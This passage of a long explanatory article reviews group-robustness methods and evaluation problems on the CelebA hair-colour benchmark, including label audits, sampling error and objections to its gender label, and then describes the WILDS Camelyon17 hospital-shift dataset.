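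ERM scored 79.7% in the experiment by Idrissi and colleagues, 32 points higher than in *Just Train Twice*, even though both papers tuned it on worst-group validation accuracy. The reason is unclear. Idrissi and colleagues selected a model with an L2 penalty of 0.1, but ERM scored only 37.8% with the same penalty in the experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, so the penalty alone can't explain the gap. Group DRO's advantage over the 79.7% baseline is 7 points, instead of about 40 over the weaker one.

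Subsampling by group is also faster than Group DRO, with a median epoch time of 5 minutes across four datasets, compared with 39. Without strong regularization, subsampling by group lost 1.5 points on average and Group DRO lost 10.3. Unlike reweighting, subsampling affects even networks that fit their training data perfectly.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a ResNet50 turns 2,048 numbers, called features, into a score for each class. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes that ERM often learns the right features but gives them the wrong weights in this layer. Its method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), changes only those weights:

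1. Train a network with ERM, using no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and compute the features of the validation images with the rest of the network.
3. Select equal numbers of validation images from each group. In CelebA, this means all 182 blond men and 182 random images from each of the other groups, or 728 per selection.
4. Fit a new last layer to these images by logistic regression, with an L1 penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
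5. Repeat with ten random selections and average the weights.

On CelebA, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% and lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 91.3%. Each of the ten fits used 728 images and left the features unchanged. The new layer still classified most blond men correctly, so the ERM network must already have contained most of the information needed to do this.

The same paper tested the idea on artificial images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the network ignored the bottom half and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. Training a new last layer still gave high worst-group accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It worked less well with photographs of cars and trucks, so ERM does not always learn the harder feature well enough.

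Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied DFR to networks trained with Group DRO or reweighting. After DFR, these networks scored at most 1 to 2 points higher than ERM networks on any of the datasets. Group DRO's usual advantage therefore comes mostly from better weights in the last layer rather than better features.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can lose important information before the last layer. They select features from all layers and report higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

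### Scores and group labels compared

The table's CelebA figures for ERM, *Learning from Failure* and JTT come from *Just Train Twice*, and those for Group DRO come from the original experiment by Sagawa and colleagues. The figures for the balancing recipes come from Idrissi and colleagues, who list no average accuracies for them. The table also includes Correct-n-Contrast, which, like JTT, starts from a first network's mistakes. It then trains a second network to produce similar features for images that share a label but received different predictions from the first.

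| Method | Year of result | Worst group | Average | Group labels in training set | Group labels in validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 2021 | 47.2% | 95.6% | None | Tuning |
| **Learning from Failure** | 2021 | 77.2% | 85.1% | None | Tuning |
| **JTT** | 2021 | 81.1% | 88.0% | None | Tuning |
| **Correct-n-Contrast** | 2022 | 88.8% | 89.9% | None | Tuning |
| **Reweighting by class** | 2021 | 82.9% | Not listed | None | Tuning |
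| **Reweighting by group** | 2021 | 84.3% | Not listed | All | Tuning |
| **Subsampling by group** | 2021 | 85.6% | Not listed | All | Tuning |
| **DFR** | 2022 | 88.3% | 91.3% | None | Tuning and training the last layer |
| **SSA** | 2022 | 89.8% | 92.8% | None | Tuning and training the gender predictor |
| **PG-DRO** | 2023 | 90.0% | 92.2% | None | Tuning and training the gender predictor |
| **Group DRO** | 2019 | 88.9% | 92.9% | All | Tuning |

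The five highest worst-group scores are within 1.7 points of each other. This gap amounts to about three photographs of blond men, which is too few to rank the methods. Their average accuracies differ more. Correct-n-Contrast and Group DRO do almost equally well on the worst group, but Group DRO's average accuracy is 3 points higher.

### Results without group labels for model selection

Every method in the table uses group labels from the validation set, including those that use none in training. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tested how much this matters by tuning on average validation accuracy instead. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 81.1% to 40.6% for JTT and from 77.2% to 24.4% for *Learning from Failure*. Both results are below ERM's 47.2%, although that ERM model was tuned with group labels. Tuning on average accuracy typically led to weaker L2 penalties and longer training.

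A small number of labels may be enough, since JTT still reached 82.2% with only 5% of the validation set. But that subset contains so few blond men that a single photograph changes the measured validation accuracy by more than 10 points. Another sample of the same size could therefore lead to a different choice of model.

Across their four datasets, Idrissi and colleagues found that selecting models by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by between 10 points, for subsampling by group, and 24 points, for subsampling by class. They concluded that group labels matter more for model selection than for training.

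Some methods described as needing no group labels still use them to select models. Ghosal and Li describe a version of PG-DRO that predicts the attribute without any annotated examples, and they list it as using no group labels. It scored 88.8% on CelebA. But they also state that they select models by worst-group validation accuracy, which cannot be computed without group labels.

Yang and colleagues looked for a selection criterion that needs only class labels, and suggested worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever class the model does worst on. They used several criteria to decide when to stop training, and compared each choice with the stopping point that had the best worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, stopping at the highest average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 18.6 points below that best, while stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy gave one 5.0 points below. The plain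 mean of the class accuracies did slightly better on CelebA, at 4.4 points below, but worst-class accuracy was the best criterion on average over six datasets.

Worst-class accuracy helps on CelebA because blond men belong to the rare class, but it only weakly reflects how well a model does on them, since they are only 6% of the blond people in the validation set. Raising accuracy on blond men from 40% to 90% would raise accuracy on the blond class by 3 points, and a slight drop in accuracy on blond women could hide the improvement. The accuracy lost by using this criterion also varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points.

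Yang and colleagues also ran each method with and without group labels. For the second column below, they selected models by worst-class accuracy, and methods that normally use groups used classes instead.

| Method | Worst group, with group labels for training and validation | Worst group, with no group labels |
|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 62.6% | 57.6% |
| **Learning from Failure** | 53.0% | 53.0% |
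| **JTT** | 70.0% | 48.3% |
| **Resampling** | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| **Reweighting** | 89.7% | 69.6% |
| **Group DRO** | 89.0% | 68.3% |
| **DFR** | 90.4% | 73.7% |

The best result without group labels was 74.1%, achieved by sampling the two hair classes equally often. DFR lost almost 17 points, more than the selection criterion typically accounts for. DFR fitted its new last layer to data with balanced classes instead of balanced groups, so the correlation between hair class and gender remained.

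JTT and *Learning from Failure*, the two methods designed to train without group labels, did worse than ERM. They also did much worse here than in *Just Train Twice*, even with group labels available for tuning. JTT's 70.0% has a standard deviation of 10.2 points over three seeds, so part of that difference could be chance.

### Pretraining and architecture

The networks in the first table are ResNet50s pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Izmailov and colleagues used ERM followed by DFR throughout and varied the network and its pretraining. The choice of pretraining strongly affected worst-group accuracy, while strong regularization made little difference on most benchmarks. Networks with higher accuracy on ordinary test data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after DFR.

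Worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached 92% with ConvNeXt, a newer type of image network. That is almost 4 points higher than DFR with a ResNet50, a gap more than twice the spread among the five best methods in the first table. If a new method is tested only with a better network, readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from the method.

Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger collections consistently improved results on image datasets. Pretraining with labels worked better than pretraining without them in most experiments. Neither ResNets nor vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, were better in all cases.

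### Scores in 2025 and 2026

All the scores above date from 2019 to 2023 and are best read as historical results, but recent papers still use them for comparison. *SAGE* (2026) lists DFR at 88.3% and Group DRO at 88.9% as baselines that use group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still ranks methods that use only validation group labels in a separate category. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses the standard training and validation sets.

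Results with large vision-language models are harder to compare. *HSFM* uses features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The paper created CelebA\*, the smaller dataset with the stronger gender correlation described above, partly because extracting these features for all of CelebA would take a lot of compute. At 90% accuracy, the standard error for a CelebA\* test group of 100 images is 3 points. A score on CelebA\* is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would rank on the standard test.

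Newer networks may well have passed the 92% that ConvNeXt reached in 2022. A higher score would count as a record for methods that use few group labels only if it came from the standard test set and the researchers reported which labels they used for training and tuning.

### Is CelebA too easy?

Joshi and colleagues, who created the SpuCo benchmark, object that CelebA is too easy. Networks learn gender early in training, so a method can identify the minority group from early mistakes. The task also has only two classes and four groups, which makes balancing simple.

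*Lazy vs hasty* (2022) trained a small ResNet on 20,000 CelebA images and found that it learned the majority examples faster but relied more on the spurious correlation. JTT's first network misclassified 95% of the blond men. Subsampling by group used only 3% of the training images and came within 1.3 points of Group DRO, which led Idrissi and colleagues to ask whether the common benchmarks pose a real problem.

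Balancing is also much harder with more groups. NICO++, a dataset in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, has 60 classes and six attributes. Some of its groups have no training images, so reweighting cannot balance them.

However, most of the CelebA images on JTT's list of early mistakes showed blond women, who fit the usual pattern but have the rare label. Early mistakes on CelebA therefore do not single out the people for whom gender is misleading. Gender may also be a weaker shortcut than the artificial ones in other datasets. Delzer and Bender expected it to mislead their models less than the other confounders they tested, such as watermarks.

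The results without group labels are stronger evidence that classifying hair colour on CelebA is not easy in general, because the best method without them still misclassified about a quarter of the worst group. The task is easy mainly for researchers who already know that the spurious correlation is with gender and have gender labels.

A good score with four groups doesn't show that a method can handle hundreds, so the objection about the number of groups is still valid. But a test can be harder without more groups, as Group DRO's low scores on CelebA's necklace and heavy-makeup labels show.

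## CelebA's annotations, its gender label and its smallest test group

Worst-group accuracy on CelebA hair colour is usually the accuracy on the 180 blond men in the official test set, a count that *HSFM* and *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) confirm. Each misclassified photograph therefore lowers this group's accuracy by 0.56 percentage points.

### Sampling error with 180 photographs

The standard error of a model's accuracy p on n photographs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 88% on 180 photographs, it is 2.4 percentage points. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 83% to 93% for the same model's accuracy on other photographs of blond men from the same source. The interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the photographs as independent and CelebA has about 20 per person. If each man appeared three times, and errors on photographs of the same man had a correlation of 0.3,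 the standard error would be 3.1 points.

Many published gaps are smaller than that. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, list DFR as the best method on CelebA at 87.78% and Group DRO at 87.22%, a difference of one photograph. Six methods in Le and colleagues' comparison score between 88.3% and 90.3%, a range equivalent to fewer than four photographs in the official test set. Three of the six scores come from other papers, and the test set that Le and colleagues describe has 285 blond men, so the scores may not all come from the same photographs.

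Comparing two models on the same photographs is more precise than comparing their separate confidence intervals, because only the photographs on which they disagree matter. If they disagree on 20 of the 180, one model has to be right on at least 15 of those 20, a gap of 5.6 points, for a two-sided sign test to reach the usual 5% level. The smallest gap that can reach that level is six photographs, or 3.3 points, and only if the models disagree on no others. The test requires each model's prediction for each photograph, which a table of accuracies doesn't contain.

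The standard deviations printed next to many scores measure variation between training runs. Le and colleagues, for example, list SPARE, a method that infers groups early in training, at 90.3% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Researchers test every run on the same photographs, so a score can be stable across runs and still be several points off for blond men in general.

### The lowest of four noisy scores

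Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of four measured accuracies, so on average it underestimates the true value when the groups' true accuracies are close. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in every group. If it scores low on the 180 blond men by chance, that score becomes the worst-group accuracy, but a high score there doesn't cancel this out, because another group is then the worst, at a little under 90%. The expected worst-group accuracy is about 88.9%, and it would be about 86.9% with only 100 test photographs in each group, as in the CelebA\* version from *HSFM*.

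The bias almost disappears when one group is far behind the others, as with ERM, so it lowers the scores of methods that make the groups equal. A one-point bias is small next to ERM's deficit of about 40 points in the original experiment, but it is as large as many of the gaps between the leading methods.

Model selection adds more noise, because the validation set has only 182 blond men. Suppose a researcher tries 16 hyperparameter settings, as Yang and colleagues did, and all of them have a true accuracy of 88% on this group. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 92% on validation. Reporting accuracy on a separate test set avoids this inflation, but the researcher may still have chosen a worse setting. Under the same assumption, a setting with a true accuracy of 87% would beat one with 90% on validation almost one time in five. In practice, the settings are compared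 on the same photographs and share many errors, so the comparison is somewhat more reliable.

The worst group can also change. Le and colleagues list the accuracy on all four groups for several methods, including DCWP and their own PruSC, which both remove part of a trained network's connections:

| Method | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 78.5% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 50.2% |
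| **DCWP** | 75.9% | 92.7% | 97.0% | 81.8% |
| **DFR** | 84.9% | 85.6% | 94.9% | 85.6% |
| **Group DRO** | 88.5% | 91.1% | 93.5% | 88.8% |
| **PruSC** | 90.5% | 90.8% | 89.6% | 91.2% |

Blond men are the worst group only for ERM. PruSC does best on blond men and worst on blond women. DCWP's minimum, 75.9%, is for non-blond women, so the minimum alone doesn't show how well a method does on blond men. Part of this pattern comes from the training data that Le and colleagues describe, which has only 1,558 non-blond women, compared with 71,629 in the official training set. This difference also makes their ERM baseline hard to compare with others.

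### Audits of the labels

The calculations so far assume that the labels are correct. CelebA's creators said that a professional company had annotated the images, but they didn't describe the procedure or estimate its accuracy. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) checked the labels in three ways.

Two people independently labelled 1,000 random photographs for all 40 attributes. They disagreed about blond hair in 101 photographs, gender in 23 and eyeglasses in 3. They disagreed about high cheekbones in 512, which is no better than chance. For blond hair, 101 disagreements is a lot because only 15% of the photographs have that attribute. If each person marked about 150 photographs as blond, both marked only about 100 of the same ones.

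Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate face pictures in CelebA. The two copies had contradictory hair labels in 112 pairs and contradictory gender labels in 12. The pairs contained 1,606 blond labels, so about 7% of the pictures labelled blond in these pairs had a copy labelled non-blond. Either label could be wrong, and comparing the copies would not reveal a mistake that the annotators made on both.

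Finally, they estimated error rates for the 12 attributes on which the first pair of annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time. For each attribute, two people agreed on the correct value for at least 1,000 photographs. The first pair had agreed on blond hair only 90% of the time, so the audit gives no error rate for the label that matters most here. For gender, 4.2% of the photographs marked male were mislabeled, compared with 0.2% of those marked not male. The auditors saw only cropped faces, and the original annotators may have seen more of each picture.

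Other audits cover the dataset more broadly. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have at least one wrong label, and concludes that CelebA may not be suitable as a general benchmark for imbalanced classification. Because each image has 40 labels, independent errors in only 1% of labels would be enough to produce that figure. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) found mistakes in 15 of 100 random images, again counting several labels per image. *MAAD-Face* (2020) compared CelebA's labels with human judgements and found an average accuracy of 85%, though the average includes subjective attributes and the paper calls its results indicators rather than absolute values.

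*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) takes the closest look at CelebA's hair-colour labels. It made all four groups the same size in training, which removed the correlation between hair colour and gender, but worst-group accuracy was still only 89%. The misclassified photographs included many blond people labelled non-blond, one of them a man, and a non-blond woman labelled blond. The paper chose these photographs because the model had got them wrong, so they confirm that labelling errors exist but don't show how common they are.

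### How wrong labels cap the score

If a share e of a group's hair labels is wrong, a perfect classifier scores 1 − e on that group. An imperfect one loses some correct answers to wrong labels but also gains some credit when its mistake matches the annotator's. If the two kinds of error are independent, a model with true accuracy a has an expected score of

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

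The table applies this formula to the 180 blond men.

| Wrong labels | Photographs affected | Highest expected score | True accuracy behind a score of 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0 | 100% | 88.0% |
| **2%** | about 4 | 98% | 89.6% |
| **5%** | 9 | 95% | 92.2% |
| **10%** | 18 | 90% | 97.5% |
| **12%** | about 22 | 88% | 100% |

If 10% of the group's labels were wrong, a method that scored 88% would have almost no room to improve. ConvNeXt's score of 92% suggests that random errors affect no more than about 8% of the group. Systematic errors could be more common, because a model can learn to reproduce them. If the annotators regularly marked light brown hair as blond, for example, a model could learn to do the same and still score well.

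Even rare labeling mistakes can affect a large share of a small group. The test set has 7,535 non-blond men and 180 blond men. If annotators had marked 0.25% of the non-blond men as blond by mistake, about 19 of the 180 "blond men" would have the wrong hair label. The same 19 photographs would make almost no difference to the accuracy on non-blond men. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* treats this kind of noise as a separate and overlooked problem, and tests methods with up to 60% of the labels corrupted in the minority groups and none in the others.

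Wrong gender labels can make the group of blond men too easy, but they don't limit the score a model can reach, since it only has to get the hair colour right. In the test set, 4.2% of the photographs marked male is about 320. If these showed women and a fifth of them were blond, as among the women in the test set, about 65 of the 180 "blond men" would be blond women, whose hair colour an ordinary model easily gets right. The true number may be far smaller, since gender labels almost always matched between duplicates. Wu and colleagues did not break down the gender errors by hair colour.

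Label errors can also change which model performs better. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* found that, on ImageNet with corrected labels, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger network ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled test images rose by 6%. Relabelling is possible but slow. Wu and colleagues manually cleaned the labels of 60,858 images for a single CelebA attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open, and models trained on the corrected labels were more accurate.

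### Attributes that the four groups leave out

Hair colour in CelebA is correlated with much more than gender. The test set described by Le and colleagues gives these shares of blond people:

| Attribute | Blond among people with it | Blond among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| **Male** | 2.1% | 23.6% |
| **Heavy makeup** | 25.8% | 7.7% |
| **Lipstick** | 25.3% | 5.1% |
| **Pale skin** | 23.9% | 14.2% |
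| **No beard** | 17.3% | 1.2% |
| **Young** | 15.7% | 10.8% |

Many of these attributes are correlated with gender, and so is age. According to *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), women are 39.5% of the people marked as old, and men are 31.6% of those marked as young. An age classifier in the same paper made more than half of its mistakes on old women and young men.

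A model could also use other properties of the hair. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) reports that 46% of blond people have wavy hair, compared with 29% of the rest. Short hair also appears to be less common among blond people, but this is a judgment by eye in the same paper because CelebA has no label for hair length. *Attention IoU* (2025) cites earlier work that identified hair length and the visible area of hair as hidden biases. Without labels, nobody can compute a worst-group accuracy for them. *DDB* (2025) tries to weaken these correlations by generating extra training images, including blond people with short hair that isn't wavy.

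Average accuracy on blond men can hide lower accuracy for some of them. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, ERM scored 50.2% on blond men but 37.5% on blond people with a beard. The bearded group has only 64 test photographs, so its score has a standard error of 6 points. Its labels are also doubtful, since Wu and colleagues found no beard in 39% of the photographs whose labels implied one.

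*Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) scores hair-colour classifiers on groups defined by many CelebA attributes in turn, rather than relying on one. Its ERM model's mean group accuracy changed with the second attribute, from 87.1% for bags under the eyes to 92.5% for baldness.

Does reducing the reliance on gender increase the reliance on something else? Le and colleagues' results for age suggest that it can:

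| Method | Older non-blond people | Young non-blond people |
|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| **DFR** | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| **Group DRO** | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| **PruSC** | 81.4% | 92.8% |

ERM was more accurate on older non-blond people than on young ones. The other three methods were 6 to 11 points less accurate on the older group than on the young one. More frequent "blond" predictions can't fully explain this reversal, because Group DRO and PruSC made fewer mistakes than ERM on young non-blond people.

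The mix of men and women among older people doesn't explain it either. Group DRO scored 88.5% on non-blond women and 91.1% on non-blond men. If age made no difference within each gender, its accuracy on older non-blond people would fall between those two figures, whatever the mix, but it was 84.5%. A possible reason is that grey hair can look blond in a photograph, so the models may be confusing two hair colours rather than using age as a shortcut. Either way, results for the four standard groups wouldn't reveal the problem.

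### Objections to the gender label

*Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) notes that CelebA's documentation contains little information about who assigned the binary Male labels, how they handled ambiguous cases or how consistent they were. The paper therefore limits its findings to the labels and makes no claims about anyone's gender identity or biological sex. It suggests that future work use self-reported gender information.

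Bell and colleagues argue that a benchmark built on the link between hair colour and a binary gender label assigned by an outsider reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. They write: "It is our firm view that CelebA should not be used for benchmarking." They object even though CelebA met all three of their criteria for a valid test. More careful labelling would not remove the objection, because annotators would still be deciding someone else's gender from a picture.

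Some methods, such as SSA and PG-DRO, predict missing gender labels. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) object that such guesses can assign people to the wrong group, violate the privacy of those who chose not to disclose the information, and be misused. Their alternative, Worst-off DRO, keeps the known group labels. For the other images, it looks for the group assignment that maximises the worst-group loss while keeping the overall group proportions close to those in the labelled part, and it trains the network to reduce that loss. The algorithm still gives each person provisional group weights, but it chooses them to make the loss high, not to estimate that person's gender.

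*Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) also calls many of CelebA's categories subjective or harmful and reports that its gender and age labels are often wrong. It concludes that many datasets designed for training face-analysis systems are unsuitable for evaluating bias.

Researchers keep using CelebA partly because they have had few alternatives. Speth and Hand, in *Automated Label Noise Identification for Facial Attribute Recognition*, described it as the only large dataset for recognizing facial attributes and said that the field relied on it too heavily. CelebA also has group labels and years of earlier scores for comparison. Delzer and Bender used the hair-colour task in 2026 but acknowledged that the labels are inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate.

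Some research also needs gender labels to detect unequal treatment. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* studies the dataset because its celebrity photographs reflect how the media present men and women. This justification for gender labels is weaker for the hair-colour benchmark, where gender is mostly a convenient example of a spurious attribute. A researcher who only wants to test whether a method can overcome a shortcut could use Waterbirds, which requires no labels for people.

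## Camelyon17: five hospitals, one held out for testing

Camelyon17 avoids most of CelebA's labelling problems. Whether tissue contains tumour is a medical question, and pathologists can check doubtful cases with a second stain. The images come from CAMELYON17, a 2017 competition in finding breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Koh and colleagues later cut 50 of the slides into small patches for WILDS, and this version is standard in robustness research.

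### The original challenge

Breast cancer typically spreads first to the lymph nodes in the armpit. Surgeons remove the nodes that the tumour drains into, and pathologists search thin, stained sections of them for metastases, the tumours that form when cancer spreads. The search is slow, and small metastases are easy to miss.

*From detection of individual metastases to classification of lymph node status* (Bandi, Geessink and colleagues, 2018) describes a challenge modelled on this work. An algorithm received five slides per patient and had to determine the patient's stage, which depends on the size of the metastases and the number of nodes that contain them. A macro-metastasis is larger than 2 mm, a micro-metastasis is usually between 0.2 and 2 mm, and smaller deposits count as isolated tumour cells.

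The organizers created artificial patients by grouping slides from different people at the same hospital, which gave the hospitals a similar mix of stages. On the CAMELYON17 website, they warn participants never to assume that a patient's five slides came from one person.

Bandi and colleagues scored the algorithms with a weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

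A patient placed k stages away from the correct stage adds k² to the disagreement, so large errors lower the score far more than small ones. Perfect staging scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. The 23 teams scored between −0.13 and 0.90. The best team staged 76 of the 100 test patients correctly but recognized only 11.4% of the slides whose largest deposit was isolated tumour cells.

The challenge's training and test sets both contained slides from all five hospitals. A team could therefore train on every hospital's colours, so the challenge did not test algorithms on an unseen hospital.

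### From slides to patches

Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) describe how the slides were labelled in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*. For ten slides from each hospital, experienced observers outlined every metastasis, and a second observer or a pathology resident checked the outlines. When they were unsure from the ordinary stain, they looked at a neighbouring section stained for the protein cytokeratin, which makes metastases much easier to see.

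Litjens and colleagues also re-examined slides on which the best algorithms disagreed with the slide-level label, and corrected 3 of 1,399 labels. This isn't directly comparable with the audits of CelebA, but it suggests that label errors are a much smaller concern here.

A single slide can take up several gigabytes. Koh and colleagues reduced each dimension by a factor of four and cut the tissue into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, each about 0.09 mm wide. The label depends only on the central 32 by 32 pixels, one ninth of the patch:

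- A tumour patch has at least one pixel of tumour in its centre.
- A normal patch has no tumour in its centre, and normal tissue covers at least 20% of it.
- Koh and colleagues discarded patches that met neither condition.

A patch is labelled as tumour if its central region contains even one pixel of tumour, so tumour near the edge of the patch doesn't count. Labels along the border of a metastasis therefore depend on where the annotator drew the outline. This affects a larger share of the patches in small metastases, which are mostly border.

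The 50 slides produced 455,954 patches, which WILDS divides as follows:

| | Source | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Three hospitals | 30 | 302,436 |
| **In-distribution validation** | The same three hospitals | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| **Out-of-distribution validation** | A fourth hospital | 10 | 34,904 |
| **Test** | A fifth hospital | 10 | 85,054 |

Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most different from those of the other hospitals. This makes the test deliberately hard, so accuracy at a typical new hospital could be higher. The fourth hospital is for model selection.

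The in-distribution validation set is easier than its name implies. It contains about a tenth of the patches from the training slides, and neighbouring patches overlap by two thirds of their area. Many validation patches therefore show tissue that also appears in training patches. Koh and colleagues provide no in-distribution test set because, they argue, nobody in practice would have labels for only a random sample of a slide's patches.

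### Stains, scanners and patients

The standard stain combines hematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue, with eosin, which colours most other tissue in shades of pink. The exact shades depend on several staining steps, which differ between laboratories.

The scanners also differ, but the five hospitals used only three. According to Litjens and colleagues, the slides from Radboud University Medical Center, Canisius-Wilhelmina Hospital and Rijnstate Hospital were all scanned on the same machine at Radboud. University Medical Center Utrecht and LabPON, a pathology laboratory in the east of the Netherlands, each used a different model. Any colour differences among the first three hospitals must therefore come from the tissue or its preparation. WILDS identifies the hospitals only by number, and Koh and colleagues do not say whether the test hospital is one of the two with its own scanner.

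The patients are harder to compare. Koh and colleagues mention that patients at different hospitals may differ in age, severity of illness and cancer subtype. But *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology* notes that CAMELYON17 has no information on the subtype of the original tumours. The organizers also selected slides by type of metastasis, so the dataset doesn't reflect how common each type is at each hospital.

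Koh and colleagues conclude that staining is the main source of variation. They cite *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (Tellez, Litjens and colleagues, 2019), which used the same 50 slides but trained only on Radboud's and tested on those from the other four hospitals. According to Koh and colleagues, it shows that specialized methods that vary the colours during training can close the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. If so, differences between patients can't account for much of the gap.

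The evidence on whether the stain or the scanner matters more is weaker, because both change an image's colours and a method that corrects for one may also correct for the other. Tellez and colleagues compared the average hue and saturation of patches from each hospital, which doesn't separate the two causes.

The original challenge provides mixed evidence on how much harm the differences do. Bandi and colleagues call proper handling of stain variation "key to good performance", and most of the leading teams addressed it. But the fourth-place team made no adjustment for colour and developed its algorithm only on Radboud and Utrecht slides from an earlier challenge. It still scored a kappa of 0.86 on test patients from all five hospitals. Its three networks were pretrained on ordinary photographs and used larger, more detailed patches than WILDS does, so a change of hospital may harm some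 systems less than others.

### Why the hospital doesn't predict the label

Koh and colleagues balanced the classes within each hospital and each split. They kept nearly all the tumour patches, then drew normal patches at random until the two numbers matched. Suppose that hospital h supplies a share p(h) of the training patches. Half of its patches show tumour, as do half of all patches, so

p(h, tumour) = p(h) × 1/2 = p(h) × p(tumour)

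The same holds for normal patches, so hospital and label are independent. Their mutual information is exactly zero, compared with 0.084 bits for gender and hair colour in CelebA's training set.

Camelyon17 therefore has no counterpart to CelebA's blond men. Guessing a patch's label from its training hospital alone is no more accurate than a coin toss. Weighting every combination of hospital and label equally would change how much each hospital counts, but there is no correlation between hospital and label to remove.

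A model can still fail at a new hospital. Suppose a model scores each patch by its darkness and labels everything above 50 as tumour. If normal patches score 40 and tumour patches score 60 at all three training hospitals, the model is always right there. At a new hospital with a paler stain, normal patches score 25 and tumour patches 45, so the model labels every patch normal and its accuracy falls to 50%. Lowering the threshold to 35 would make it perfect again, but nothing in the training data indicates that the threshold should change.

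*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) calls a feature stable if the probability of each label, given the feature, is the same in every environment, and unstable if that probability changes. In the example, darkness is unstable, but it looks perfectly stable across the three training hospitals, so a method that searches those hospitals for unstable features would not find it.

### Slides may still predict the label

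Koh and colleagues balanced the patches within each hospital but not within each slide, so an individual slide's colours could be correlated with the label. This is an inference from the balancing procedure, as they did not measure the correlation.

The amount of tumour varies widely between slides. According to Bandi and colleagues, all 50 slides contain metastases. The largest deposit is isolated tumour cells on 16 slides, a micro-metastasis on 17, and a macro-metastasis on 17. The centre of a patch is about 0.03 mm wide, so a round cluster 0.2 mm across covers the area of about 35 centres, and a round metastasis 2 mm across covers about 3,500.

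The made-up numbers below show what the balancing procedure would do at a hospital with only two slides:

| | Tumour patches | Normal patches available | Normal patches kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slide with a large metastasis** | 900 | 2,000 | 400 |
| **Slide with a small metastasis** | 100 | 3,000 | 600 |
| **Hospital total** | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The hospital has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, but 69% of the patches from the first slide show tumour, compared with 14% from the second. A model that recognized the slide from its colours and ignored the tissue could label 75% of the patches correctly. In this example, the mutual information between slide and label is 0.21 bits, more than twice the figure for gender and hair colour in CelebA.

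In the real data, this matters more if a model can easily tell apart slides from the same hospital. The shortcut would help on the in-distribution validation set, which uses the training slides, but not on new slides from any hospital. WILDS has no labelled set of new slides from the three training hospitals, so the drop in accuracy at the test hospital combines the effects of new slides and a new hospital.

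### Average accuracy at one hospital

The official metric is average accuracy over the 85,054 patches from the test hospital, not worst-group accuracy, the usual metric for CelebA. Half the patches show tumour and half are normal, so a model that guesses at random or always gives the same answer scores 50%.

Average accuracy gives most of the weight to large metastases. A model that missed a cluster of 35 tumour patches would lose only 0.04 percentage points of accuracy, even though finding that cluster could change a patient's stage. The WILDS score barely reflects isolated tumour cells, which were the hardest cases in the original challenge.

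The balanced classes also make the score a poor guide to clinical use, where tumour is much rarer. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of tumour patches and 90% of normal patches. In the WILDS test set, nine out of ten patches it flags would contain tumour. If only 1% of patches contained tumour, about one in twelve flagged patches would contain it.

The size of the test set can also make accuracy estimates look more precise than they are. Its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides, and overlapping patches from the same slide are far from independent. If all the patches were independent, the usual formula would give a standard error of less than 0.2 points for a model with 70% accuracy. The test also covers a single hospital, so it can't measure how much accuracy varies between new hospitals.

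### ERM, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO

Koh and colleagues compared ERM with three methods that use the hospital labels during training:

- CORAL adds a penalty when the network's last-layer features have different means or covariances at different hospitals. It pushes the network towards features that look statistically alike everywhere.
- IRM, or invariant risk minimization, adds a penalty when the best final classifier for a set of features differs between hospitals. It allows the features themselves to vary, as long as they relate to the label in the same way.
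- Group DRO treats each training hospital as a group, whereas CelebA's groups combine a label and an attribute.

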